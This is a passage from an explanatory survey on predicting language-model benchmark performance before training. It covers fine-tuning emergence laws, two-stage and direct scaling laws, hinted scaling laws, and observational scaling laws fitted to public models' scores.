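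A prompt may not act like a tiny fine-tuning set, so Snell and colleagues tested the idea. They fitted the law to copies saved during the training of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA. They then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions to find the actual hinge. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the hinge, which was their standard for success. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, as in all these formulas.) Finally, they discarded the better copies one by one to see how early the forecast would still have worked.

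| Benchmark | Compute of the first model to beat chance, relative to the best model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is somewhat optimistic, since a slightly later forecast narrowly failed. Even so, the forecasts used only models that had no useful ability at the task when prompted. Forecasting from such models is much harder than extending a curve that has already started to rise. The method predicts when the rise will begin, but the study did not test whether it can predict its steepness.

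For APPS, the law predicted the hinge at a loss 0.15 nats lower than that of the largest LLaMA 2. Snell and colleagues estimated that reaching it would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No larger LLaMA 2 exists to check this against. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in loss. If 0.15 nats corresponds to 4.6 times the parameters, an error of 0.1 nats, which still counts as a success by the study's standard, would change the estimate nearly threefold.

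The method requires training data for the task, typically at least a few hundred examples. MMLU had no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured accuracy on a separate validation set. For a new kind of task, someone would have to write the examples first. Snell and colleagues also warn that the law may not hold for other architectures or for models trained on a larger model's outputs. They add that a modest amount of fine-tuning may do little to improve agents, which have to combine many skills.

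Fine-tuning may also work less well on harder reasoning. When Koh and colleagues fine-tuned their 1-billion-parameter model at intervals during training, its accuracy explained 29 percent of the variation in the large model's scores on four benchmarks, compared with 35 percent without fine-tuning. But they didn't fit an emergence law, so this tests only how well the small model's accuracy tracks the large model's scores, not the forecast such a law would make.

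### Following an expert's solution

Several proposals from 2026 develop the idea of having a small model read a good solution instead of writing one. Patel and colleagues measured how closely a model followed expert solutions, which in their experiments came from stronger language models. At each token they recorded ten measures, such as the model's uncertainty and whether the expert's token was among its top five choices. They averaged each measure in eight ways that emphasised different tokens, producing 80 proxy measures.

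A combination of these measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on the six hard benchmarks, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. The researchers chose the combination using four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. The best single measure, chosen the same way, reached 0.54. Koh's rBridge, which had worked well within one model family, reached 0.33 here, so a proxy that works for one purpose may not work for another.

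Patel and colleagues also used proxies to predict which of 25 candidate bodies of training text would produce better 1-billion-parameter models. The best proxy, measured on tiny models, ranked more than 85 percent of pairs of candidates correctly with about 1/100,000 of the large model's compute. Ranking the tiny models by their benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times more compute to do as well.

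The gain was smaller for forecasting a score over time. Curves fitted to the first 80,000 steps of one 7-billion-parameter training run predicted accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points with proxies, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute, but proxies were the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. These tests were also easier than the reasoning benchmarks, and fitting the curves required some accuracy scores to start from.

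Some of this improvement may come from measuring loss on more relevant text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a model of that name, compared rankings by loss with rankings by average benchmark score. The agreement was 42 percent when the developers measured loss on held-out training documents, 87 percent on selected web pages and 93 percent on selected benchmark data. They picked some of their validation text because it agreed with benchmarks, which partly explains the high figures. The low agreement for training documents had practical consequences, because the developers had used training-text loss to choose their batch size, and a run with half that batch size then scored slightly better on the benchmarks.

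### Open-ended and long tasks

All these methods need a standard for what makes a good answer. For open-ended requests, *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a rubric, a list of requirements that an answer should meet. The base model only has to distinguish answers that satisfy the rubric from answers that don't, without writing any itself. Base models' performance on this task had a correlation of 0.91 with their finished versions' scores on AdvancedIF, a test of following instructions. Someone still has to write a rubric that captures what matters, which is difficult for something like research judgement.

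Long tasks cause a different problem, because success can be too rare to measure. A model that gets each of ten steps right 30 percent of the time completes all ten about once in 170,000 attempts, so PassUntil would often reach its limit on attempts without a success. If each attempt took an hour, even 10,000 attempts would use more than a year of machine time. A base model may also fail every attempt for a trivial reason, such as not knowing how to format a command.

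Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, avoid this problem for programming agents by testing a base model near the end of a task. They take a successful run by a strong agent on a real software problem, rerun the project's tests after each change to the code, and treat the first change that makes the tests pass as the decisive step. They then show the base model everything before that step and measure the probability it gives to the successful change, whether it can pick that change out from three that failed, and whether any of up to 32 attempts of its own passes the tests.

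They tried this on ten base models whose finished versions had known scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. When the runs came from a different benchmark, the rank correlations with those scores were 0.96 for the probability, 0.87 for the multiple-choice question and 0.95 for the model's own attempts. The correlation was −0.39 for the base models' scores on HumanEval, which tests writing short, self-contained functions, and 0.83 for RepoBench, which tests completing code within a larger project. With only ten models, the difference between RepoBench and the multiple-choice question means little.

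Developers also train their models differently after pretraining, so Yu and colleagues gave three base models the same further training. Before this training, the models attempted the decisive step themselves and succeeded on 13, 35 and 47 percent of problems. After it, they scored 29, 53 and 61 percent respectively on SWE-bench Verified.

The measures rank models but don't predict when an ability will first appear. They also leave out most of the work that makes a task long, because the stronger agent has already found the relevant files, understood the bug and made the earlier changes. All the successful runs came from models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which could already do the work. For a task that no model can yet do, a person would have to supply the whole run, including every command and its output.

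## Can accuracy be predicted from training compute?

A developer whose small models already score above chance can fit a curve to their scores and extend it to the compute of the next model. The simplest method fits accuracy directly against training compute. Most researchers instead predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, because loss follows a more regular trend than accuracy does.

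### Two-stage prediction

The longer route is called two-stage prediction, and it works like this:

1. Train a series of small models with different numbers of parameters, N, and training tokens, D. Record each model's accuracy on the test and its task loss, which is its average loss on the correct answers.
2. Fit a formula for the task loss, such as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the form used in the Chinchilla paper.
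3. Fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that converts task loss into accuracy.
4. Put the large model's N and D into the first formula, and put the loss that comes out into the second.

A common form of the sigmoid is

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(loss − L₀)))

where b is the chance level, a is the distance from chance to the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which a model has covered half that distance, and k sets the steepness.

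In an invented example, a test has four options, and b = 25 percent, a = 70 percentage points, L₀ = 1.0 and k = 10. The task loss can't fall below 0.2, and the part above 0.2 shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Accuracy | Accuracy if the loss were 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.70 | 25% | 25% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.40 | 26% | 26% |
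| 10²¹ | 1.16 | 37% | 33% |
| 10²² | 0.97 | 66% | 57% |
| 10²³ | 0.81 | 86% | 81% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.69 | 92% | 90% |

The last column shows the effect of overestimating the loss by 0.05 in the first stage. This barely changes the forecast when accuracy is near chance, but lowers it by 9 points at 10²² FLOP. The error in accuracy is roughly the error in loss multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid. The sigmoid is steepest at its midpoint, where the slope is ak/4, or 1.75 points of accuracy for every 0.01 of loss in this example.

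Forecasts of general loss can be very accurate. The Marin project trained Delphi, a family of open models that share one recipe, and published its loss forecast for the largest model in advance. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2 percent and used 300 times less compute than the model. If a task loss of about 1 were equally predictable, the resulting error in the example would be at most 0.35 points.

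Other loss forecasts for the same family were less accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) gave a neural network the results of 81 smaller Delphi runs and used it to correct a Chinchilla-style formula. Its average error on seven larger runs was 0.009 nats, half that of the Delphi team's earlier forecast. On the largest run the error was 0.032 nats, which could shift predicted accuracy by more than five points on the steep part of the example's curve. These forecasts were for loss on general text, and the loss on one test's answers may be harder to predict.

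### An average over many tasks

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues predicted the average error rate (the percentage of wrong answers) over 17 tasks, using general loss instead of task loss. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three bodies of web text. Their formula for the loss included the number of training tokens per parameter, because developers often train a small model for longer than is efficient so that it costs less to run. They then converted the loss into the average error rate with the same kind of exponential curve that Lourie and colleagues later fitted to single tasks.

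"Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks" fitted curves to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took 20 times as much compute as all six together. For models trained on RedPajama, the prediction missed by 0.05 percent of the true error rate. That was partly luck, since the same method missed by 0.14 and 2.94 percent on the other two training datasets. The method missed by 3.6 percent for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama.

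Forecasts for single tasks were far worse. This table gives the error for four of them as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

If a model's actual error rate on HellaSwag is 30 percent, a forecast with a relative error of 80 percent is off by 24 percentage points. The average across tasks is easier to predict because one task's departures from a smooth curve can cancel another's. Predicting the average helps developers compare training recipes, but it doesn't tell them whether the next model will have a particular ability.

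The good result for the average also depended heavily on one model. When Gadre and colleagues left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which accounted for about nine tenths of the compute used in the second-stage fit, the error on RedPajama rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent. They had also chosen the 17 tasks because, on each, at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance by 10 points, so the test left out abilities that small models lack. Lourie and colleagues later found clean trends in only 39 percent of the 46 tasks in the study's wider collection.

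### Model ladders and Llama 3

Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used the two stages to predict accuracy on individual tasks, a method Patel and colleagues describe as a pipeline from compute to task loss and from task loss to accuracy. The "ladder" of small models had 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The target models were one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

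On MMLU, the first stage's predictions of task loss were off by 1.3 and 0.2 percent for the two target models, and the complete forecasts of accuracy were off by 1.3 and 0.7 percent. The evaluation compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer option, instead of having the model pick a letter. Forecasts tended to get worse when the ladder included fewer models.

Meta made a much longer extrapolation for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. Meta then fitted a line relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers in ARC Challenge, a school science test. The 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest models in the fit.

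For the second stage, "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" added scores from the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones. These scores gave points higher up the sigmoid, which left less of its shape to guess. Llama 2 had different training data and a different tokenizer, which could have shifted the curve, but the forecast was only slightly too low.

This is good evidence that two-stage prediction can work over a very long range, but it is one forecast on one benchmark. Meta's report shows no other benchmark forecasts, so readers can't tell whether ARC Challenge was typical. The benchmark was also a favourable case, because Meta already had models that did fairly well on it.

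The same report gives an example of how a change in training can make such a forecast wrong. Meta's researchers ended the training of an 8-billion-parameter model with practice problems for GSM8K, the school maths test, and its score on held-out problems improved by 24 percent. Doing the same with the 405-billion-parameter model made almost no difference. A curve fitted to small models trained this way would therefore have started too high and risen too slowly.

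### A direct law

Apple's researchers argue that the detour through loss is unnecessary. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy, Q, from training compute, C, with

−log Q = A / C^α

where A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. An ordinary power law for accuracy would rise most steeply at the start and then flatten, while real scores on several benchmarks first accelerate and then slow down. This formula can do both. It has the same shape as the formula that the PassUntil study used to extrapolate tiny success rates, with compute in place of model size.

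Suppose guessing almost never succeeds on a test, and a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP gets 30 percent of it right while one trained with 10²¹ FLOP gets 45 percent. Then −ln Q, where Q is the fraction correct, is 1.204 for the first model and 0.799 for the second, which is 0.663 times as large. If another tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same factor, −ln Q falls to 0.530, and the forecast accuracy at 10²² FLOP is e^(−0.530), or about 59 percent.

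On multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

Q′ = (Q − chance) / (1 − chance)

They estimate the chance level from ten tiny models. If the test in the example had four options and a chance level of 25 percent, the two scores would become 6.7 and 26.7 percent. The law would then predict a rescaled score of 52 percent, which is 64 percent on the original scale.

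A two-point error in a score near chance can move this forecast by as much as five points. If the first score had been 28 percent, the forecast would be 69 percent, and if it had been 32, the forecast would be 61. Krajewski and colleagues saw that low scores disturbed the fit, so they left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance.

The study covers 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For its main test, the study fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, at 5.6. A more flexible curve with a bend had an average error of 2.5 points, although it did better on six of the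 benchmarks.

In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of two-stage prediction had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding, in which the second stage amplifies errors from the first. The invented example shows that this is plausible. But the two-stage curves also fitted the smaller models less closely on average, so a poor choice of curve could explain part of the gap.

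The direct law also has the advantage that it needs no task loss. For multiple-choice questions the loss on the right option is an obvious choice, but Krajewski and colleagues point out that it is less clear what to use for a programming test, where many different programs pass. They extended their law to the chance that at least one of k attempts at a programming problem succeeds, and its average error on held-out results was 2.8 points. Another version replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and data,

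−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

and had an average error of 1.8 points on larger runs and on models trained with unusually large amounts of text for their size.

Two-stage prediction can use results from models trained on different data. Meta could include Llama 2's scores in its second stage because the relation between task loss and accuracy was similar enough in the two families. A law that goes straight from compute to accuracy can't include models trained on other data, because they reach a different accuracy with the same compute. The second series of models that Krajewski and colleagues trained, on C4, stayed at chance on the maths and programming tests, although the law still fitted well on eight other tasks.

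The test of the direct law also covered a much smaller increase in compute than Meta's did. The increase was 6.7-fold, less than the step from one row of the invented table to the next, and the study doesn't show what happens over a thousandfold increase. Krajewski and colleagues say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. They tested one kind of architecture, and only after pretraining.

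### Learning the curves from other models

All these methods assume a formula for the curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues instead trained a small neural network on thousands of real accuracy curves to predict how a curve will continue. As an earlier section described, its average error on 66 tasks was little more than half that of sigmoids.

The network's training data came from *DataDecide* (2025), a collection of open models trained on 25 bodies of text. Hu and colleagues used 144 of its training runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and tracked scores on all 66 tasks throughout each run. The network receives a model's early scores and its losses on individual tokens. It also receives the amount of compute between one score and the next, so it can predict the score after a given amount of further training.

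A version of the network given only a model's own earlier scores achieved about 90 percent of the reduction in error relative to the sigmoids. The token losses accounted for the rest. Adding the average loss to the scores didn't help.

The network worked on models quite unlike those in its training data, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that is not a pure transformer. When Hu and colleagues withheld 13 tasks from its training, it still predicted scores on them better than sigmoids fitted to those tasks did. It also gives a range with each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the true scores contained 77.6 percent, so its uncertainty estimates were about right.

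Some of the errors are small because the scores were easy to predict. On MMLU, the network was off by 2.0 points on average, but always guessing the average score from its training data would have been off by only 3.9. The network's advantage was clearer on HellaSwag, where it was off by 0.5 points and guessing the average would have been off by 6.6.

More importantly, the network needs data from the first fifth of the training run it is forecasting. A developer can therefore use it to decide whether to continue a run, but not to predict a model's performance before training starts. Hu and colleagues also didn't test it on tasks where the model writes its own answer.

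Some decisions don't require a scaling curve. *DataDecide* tested how well small models predict which of two bodies of text will produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Comparing models of a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, identified the better text about 80 percent of the time. None of the eight scaling-law methods it tested did better for the same compute.

### How far ahead each method has been tested

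| Method | What it needs | Longest test | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, average of 17 tasks | Six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters | About 20 times the compute used for the fit | 0.05 to 3.6% of the error rate |
| Two-stage, model ladder on MMLU | Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters | 10 times the parameters | 0.7 to 1.3% |
| Two-stage, Llama 3 on ARC Challenge | Small models, plus stronger models from an earlier family | 3,800 times the compute of the largest small model | Slightly too low |
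| Direct law, 12 benchmarks | Small models at least 5 points above chance | 6.7 times the highest compute in the fit | 2.0 points on average |
| Learned predictor, 66 tasks | Many other training runs, plus the first fifth of the target's own | The rest of the same run | 2.0 points on average |

The errors come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. There is the least evidence for the longest extrapolation and the most for short ones. The benchmarks were also fairly easy. In May 2026, Patel and colleagues wrote that nobody had tried the earlier methods on hard reasoning tests such as graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

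None of the tests in the table shows that a method can predict an ability's first appearance. Gadre and colleagues chose tasks that very small models could already do, Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored near chance, and Meta could use results from stronger models.

### Starting from chance

The invented example shows why this is so hard. Suppose the developer has only the first two models, which score 25 and 26 percent. The true sigmoid (L₀ = 1.0, k = 10) matches their scores to within about a tenth of a point, but so does one with L₀ = 0.8 and k = 6.7. For 10²² FLOP, the second curve predicts 42 percent instead of 66. No realistic test of the two small models could distinguish the curves, even with a perfect forecast of the task loss.

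van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found this problem in the Delphi models. On GSM8K, models trained with less than 10²² FLOP solve at most about 2 percent of the problems, while the largest, trained with 10²³, solves about a quarter. When the researchers fitted both stages to the smaller models, the forecast was a flat line near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points.

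They then fitted the second stage to stronger models from other developers. This placed the sigmoid well, but the forecasts were still poor because the largest Delphi model was close to the steepest part of the curve, where errors in the predicted task loss have the largest effect on predicted accuracy. A developer training the world's most capable model couldn't use this method, because it requires other models that are already better than the one being predicted.

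Their own method makes the test easier by a controlled amount. In one version, the tester shows the model part of a worked solution. In another, a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution helps choose each token of the answer. The hint level, H, sets how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original test. Leaving out the terms for a minimum and maximum score, the law is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β₁ · log₁₀ C + β₂ · H + β₃

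where C is training compute and the β's are fitted constants. More help and more compute both raise z, so a small model with a hint can stand in for a larger one without.

Suppose β₁ is 2, β₂ is 4 and β₃ is −46. The scores would be:

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 10²¹ | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 88% | 98% |

A developer could find the three constants from the first two rows and predict that a model trained with 10²³ FLOP would score 50 percent without hints. The two small models' scores without hints would be too close to zero to measure well, but their scores with hints would not.

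Using a teacher model, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the law to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. The law predicted the GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model, trained with a thousand times that compute, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Including models trained with up to 10²² FLOP in the sigmoid fit reduced the error only to 12 points.

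They also tried partial solutions on four families of finished models, using competition maths and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The median error across these families and Delphi was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary sigmoid. But the sigmoid was sometimes a very weak baseline. Given two small Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score of nearly 100 percent for a model that scored 12.

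This is the clearest evidence so far that developers can forecast a rise in accuracy from near zero over a large increase in compute. It supports the view that small models contain useful information about an ability before it appears in their ordinary scores. Snell and colleagues also found this by fine-tuning. But the largest Delphi model already existed when van Adrichem and colleagues made their forecast, and Delphi was the only one of their five model families built as a series for studying scale.

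The type of hint also matters. On Delphi, showing part of the solution barely helped the weakest models. Those trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved at most 12 percent of the problems even after reading everything but the final answer. The best forecasts needed a teacher that used the same tokenizer and could solve the problems when given the solutions. Teachers from the Qwen and Gemma families often wrote unnatural answers that mentioned the hint, and forecasts based on them were poor.

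Accurate forecasts also required repeated training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged results over three random seeds at every compute budget except the largest. Their forecasts from nine different sets of small models had an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used one seed per budget.

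## Can results of public models predict new ones?

Few people outside the large companies can afford to train a series of models just to fit a scaling law. But developers have released hundreds of models, and public leaderboards list the models' scores on standard benchmarks. If the scores follow a common pattern, anyone could use them to forecast how a stronger model will do on a new task.

Public results are hard to use for prediction because the models come from many developers. Microsoft's Phi-2, which learned partly from synthetic text, scored 58 percent on MMLU. Meta's OPT-66B used three times as much compute and scored 27 percent, barely better than guessing. A single curve relating compute to accuracy would fit both models badly.

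*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) suggests a way around this, which is to fit a scaling law, called an observational scaling law, to the published scores of existing models. The paper proposes that a model's many benchmark scores reflect a few underlying capabilities, and that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

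### From a table of scores to a forecast

The method has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Replace the columns with a few principal components. Each component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. The weights of the first make it capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later component does the same for what is left.
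3. Within each family, fit a straight line relating the components to the logarithm of training compute.
4. Fit a sigmoid that converts the components into accuracy on the target task.

With a single component S and compute C, steps 3 and 4 are

S = θ · log₁₀ C + ν

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + α)))

Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe its efficiency, but all families share β and α. If there are several components, each has its own β.

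Here is an invented example with two benchmarks and three models, two of them from the same family, Oak.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Science | Maths | S | Target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak small | 10²¹ | 31% | 32% | −20 | 2% |
| Oak medium | 10²² | 56% | 32% | 0 | 12% |
| Elm | 10²² | 63% | 56% | 20 | 50% |

The average scores are 50 percent in science and 40 in maths, and the first component works out as

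S = 0.8 · (science − 50) + 0.6 · (maths − 40)

It captures 84 percent of the variation. The rest comes mostly from Oak medium, which is much better at science than at maths. The Oak models gain 20 points of S from a tenfold increase in compute, so an Oak model would need 10²³ FLOP to match Elm. The sigmoid that fits the last column has β = 0.1 and α = −2.

These formulas allow two kinds of forecast. Suppose another developer releases a model that scores 70 percent in science and 60 in maths. Its S is 28, so it should score 69 percent on the target task. You don't need to know the model's training compute for this forecast. The makers of Oak could also forecast the score of a model they haven't trained yet. With 10²⁴ FLOP, its S should be 40, so it should score 88 percent. The second forecast is riskier because it also assumes that the Oak family's S will keep following the same line as compute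 increases.

Ruan and colleagues mostly ran tests of the first kind. They forecast how existing models would do on one task from how those models had done on others, and they stress this in a later revision of the paper.

Their table had scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component explained about 80 percent of the variation and the first three about 97 percent. The first was close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised maths and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within families that used a consistent recipe, the logarithm of compute explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the first component.

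### Forecasts for stronger models

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), and used them to forecast the scores of the other 30. They chose four tasks from Wei and colleagues' catalogue of emergent abilities. On the two arithmetic tasks, too many of the 47 models had nearly perfect scores, so they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks.

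Their published formulas show how far the forecasts had to extrapolate. This table lists the compute a Llama 2 model would need.

| Task | Predicted score at the cutoff | Extra compute to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 16% | 2 times |
| Two-digit multiplication | 18% | 5 times |
| Unscrambling words | 9% | 14 times |
| Answering questions in Persian | 2% | 51 times |

On all four tasks, the held-out models followed the sigmoids well, and forecasts from the components were much more accurate than forecasts from compute. The curves were smooth but could be very steep. On subtraction, a fourfold increase in compute raises the predicted score from 16 to 84 percent, which would look like a jump in a model family with widely spaced sizes.

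Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The formulas for emergent tasks predicted the newer models' results well, which is strong evidence that the researchers had not simply tailored the formulas to the models they started with.

The method did less well on transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, the task that Jason Wei had singled out as hard to predict. The forecast scores rose differently from the real ones, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks measures a similar skill.

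The main test was also easier than it sounds, because the cutoff was based on compute rather than ability. Phi-2, one of the 47 supposedly weak models, scored 49 percent on HumanEval, while the largest Llama 2 scored 30 percent. Some of the forecasts were therefore for models no better than those used in the fit. The researchers partly addressed this by varying the cutoff and sometimes splitting the models by accuracy. The components beat both compute and model size in seven of eight such comparisons.

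They used the same approach to predict whether prompting techniques would keep helping as models improved. On GSM8K, their formulas predicted that a model equivalent to the smallest Llama 2 would score 6 percent with ordinary prompting and 17 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. With ten times the compute, the predicted scores rose to 17 and 61 percent. Taking the majority answer from five attempts would add only 1 point for the weaker model and 5 for the stronger one. The held-out models broadly followed these trends, although the later check found that the forecast for ordinary prompting was somewhat inaccurate.

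To test forecasts of agent performance, the researchers used two collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the best tenth of the models. Forecasts for GPT-4 were close, even though the models used in the fit scored at least 10 points lower. Programming ability had the largest weight on both benchmarks. The study had only 27 instruction-tuned models, so at most three were held out. When the researchers held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

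### Compute alone

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) had also pooled public models from different families, but took the simpler approach of fitting benchmark scores directly to compute, using a sigmoid that starts at the chance level. Owen replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss according to the Chinchilla formula, because a small model trained for an unusually long time is less capable than its actual compute would suggest.

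Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, summarise the result by saying that prediction succeeded for the overall BIG-bench score but failed for individual tasks. Ruan and colleagues' work on principal components fits this. Compute alone gave poor forecasts for the individual emergent tasks but reasonable ones for the average score over a set of hard BIG-bench tasks. Differences between model families seem to matter less when scores are averaged.

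### Predicting a family from one small model

Giving every family its own slope and starting level creates a practical problem, because many families have only three to five models. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, assume instead that all families improve at the same rate and differ only in their starting level:

skill = a + b₁ · log N + b₂ · log D + b₃ · log N · log D

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each family has its own a for each skill, but the b's are the same for every family. One small model from a family is therefore enough to estimate its a's, and the formula can then forecast a larger model's skills before anyone trains it.

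Polo and colleagues tested this method on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 families. From the family being predicted, they gave it data on only the smallest model. It usually did as well as or better than the alternatives, including versions of the methods of Owen and of Ruan and colleagues. It also predicted the programming score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fairly well. They had fewer results for AgentBench, so they had to drop the family term there to avoid overfitting.

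Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to 285 models and added a range to each forecast. When they withheld larger models from families whose smaller members were in the data, nearly all of the withheld models' real scores fell within the 95 percent ranges. The ranges were wide for GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Scores on these two tests did not rise cleanly with model size, so the wide ranges at least showed where the forecasts were weak.

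The skills are less certain than the forecasts, because what a skill seems to depend on can change with how researchers divide the benchmarks. Polo and colleagues found a "reasoning" skill, covering maths and logic puzzles, that depended mainly on model size. Cai and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers and built on the same data, separated maths from logic and found that maths depended more on the amount of training text (a coefficient of 0.77, compared with 0.43 for size).

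The formula can also produce strange recommendations. For a budget of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, Cai and colleagues calculate that the best model for maths has 70 million parameters and trains on 9.5 trillion tokens, while the best for common sense has 4.5 billion parameters and trains on 150 billion tokens. Both designs are at the edge of the range they allowed, because b₃ is close to zero. With a fixed budget, N times D is fixed too, so the formula predicts the best results when whichever has the larger coefficient is as large as possible. Most real models balance the two, so a formula can predict their results well and still be wrong about such extreme designs.

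### Forecasting agents by date

Companies rarely disclose how much compute their best models used, so Pimpale and colleagues also tried predicting from release dates. They compared six ways of forecasting the best score at a given time, using 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Some methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the first principal component or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

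| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They chose to go from date to Arena rating to score, because nearly every leading public model has an Arena rating. In February 2025, they used this route to forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026:

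- SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test: 54 percent with a simple set of tools and 87 percent with the best publicly known set-up.
- Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks: 55 and 66 percent.
- RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research: 0.73, on a scale where human experts score 1.

The two figures for SWE-bench Verified are far apart because the result depends heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with the researchers' simple tools and 62 percent with the best public set-up. This 29-point gap is larger than any of the errors in the table.

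The agent forecasts are also less certain than the table suggests. The errors come from tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, not from agent tasks, and some test periods lasted only two months. The best guess for when an agent would match the experts on RE-Bench was December 2026, but the 95 percent range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Almost all the data predates reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress might be faster than they predicted.

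A developer also can't use a date to predict what will happen if it trains its next model with ten times the compute, though a date can suggest how good the best model will be next January.

### Skill, size and contaminated scores

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, questions whether the components are capabilities. Construct validity is a term from psychology for whether a test measures the trait it is supposed to. Larger models do better on almost everything, so the first component may largely reflect model size. Principal component analysis also does not account for measurement error. If a model loses points because it misunderstands the answer format one benchmark requires, the lost points are counted as a lack of ability.

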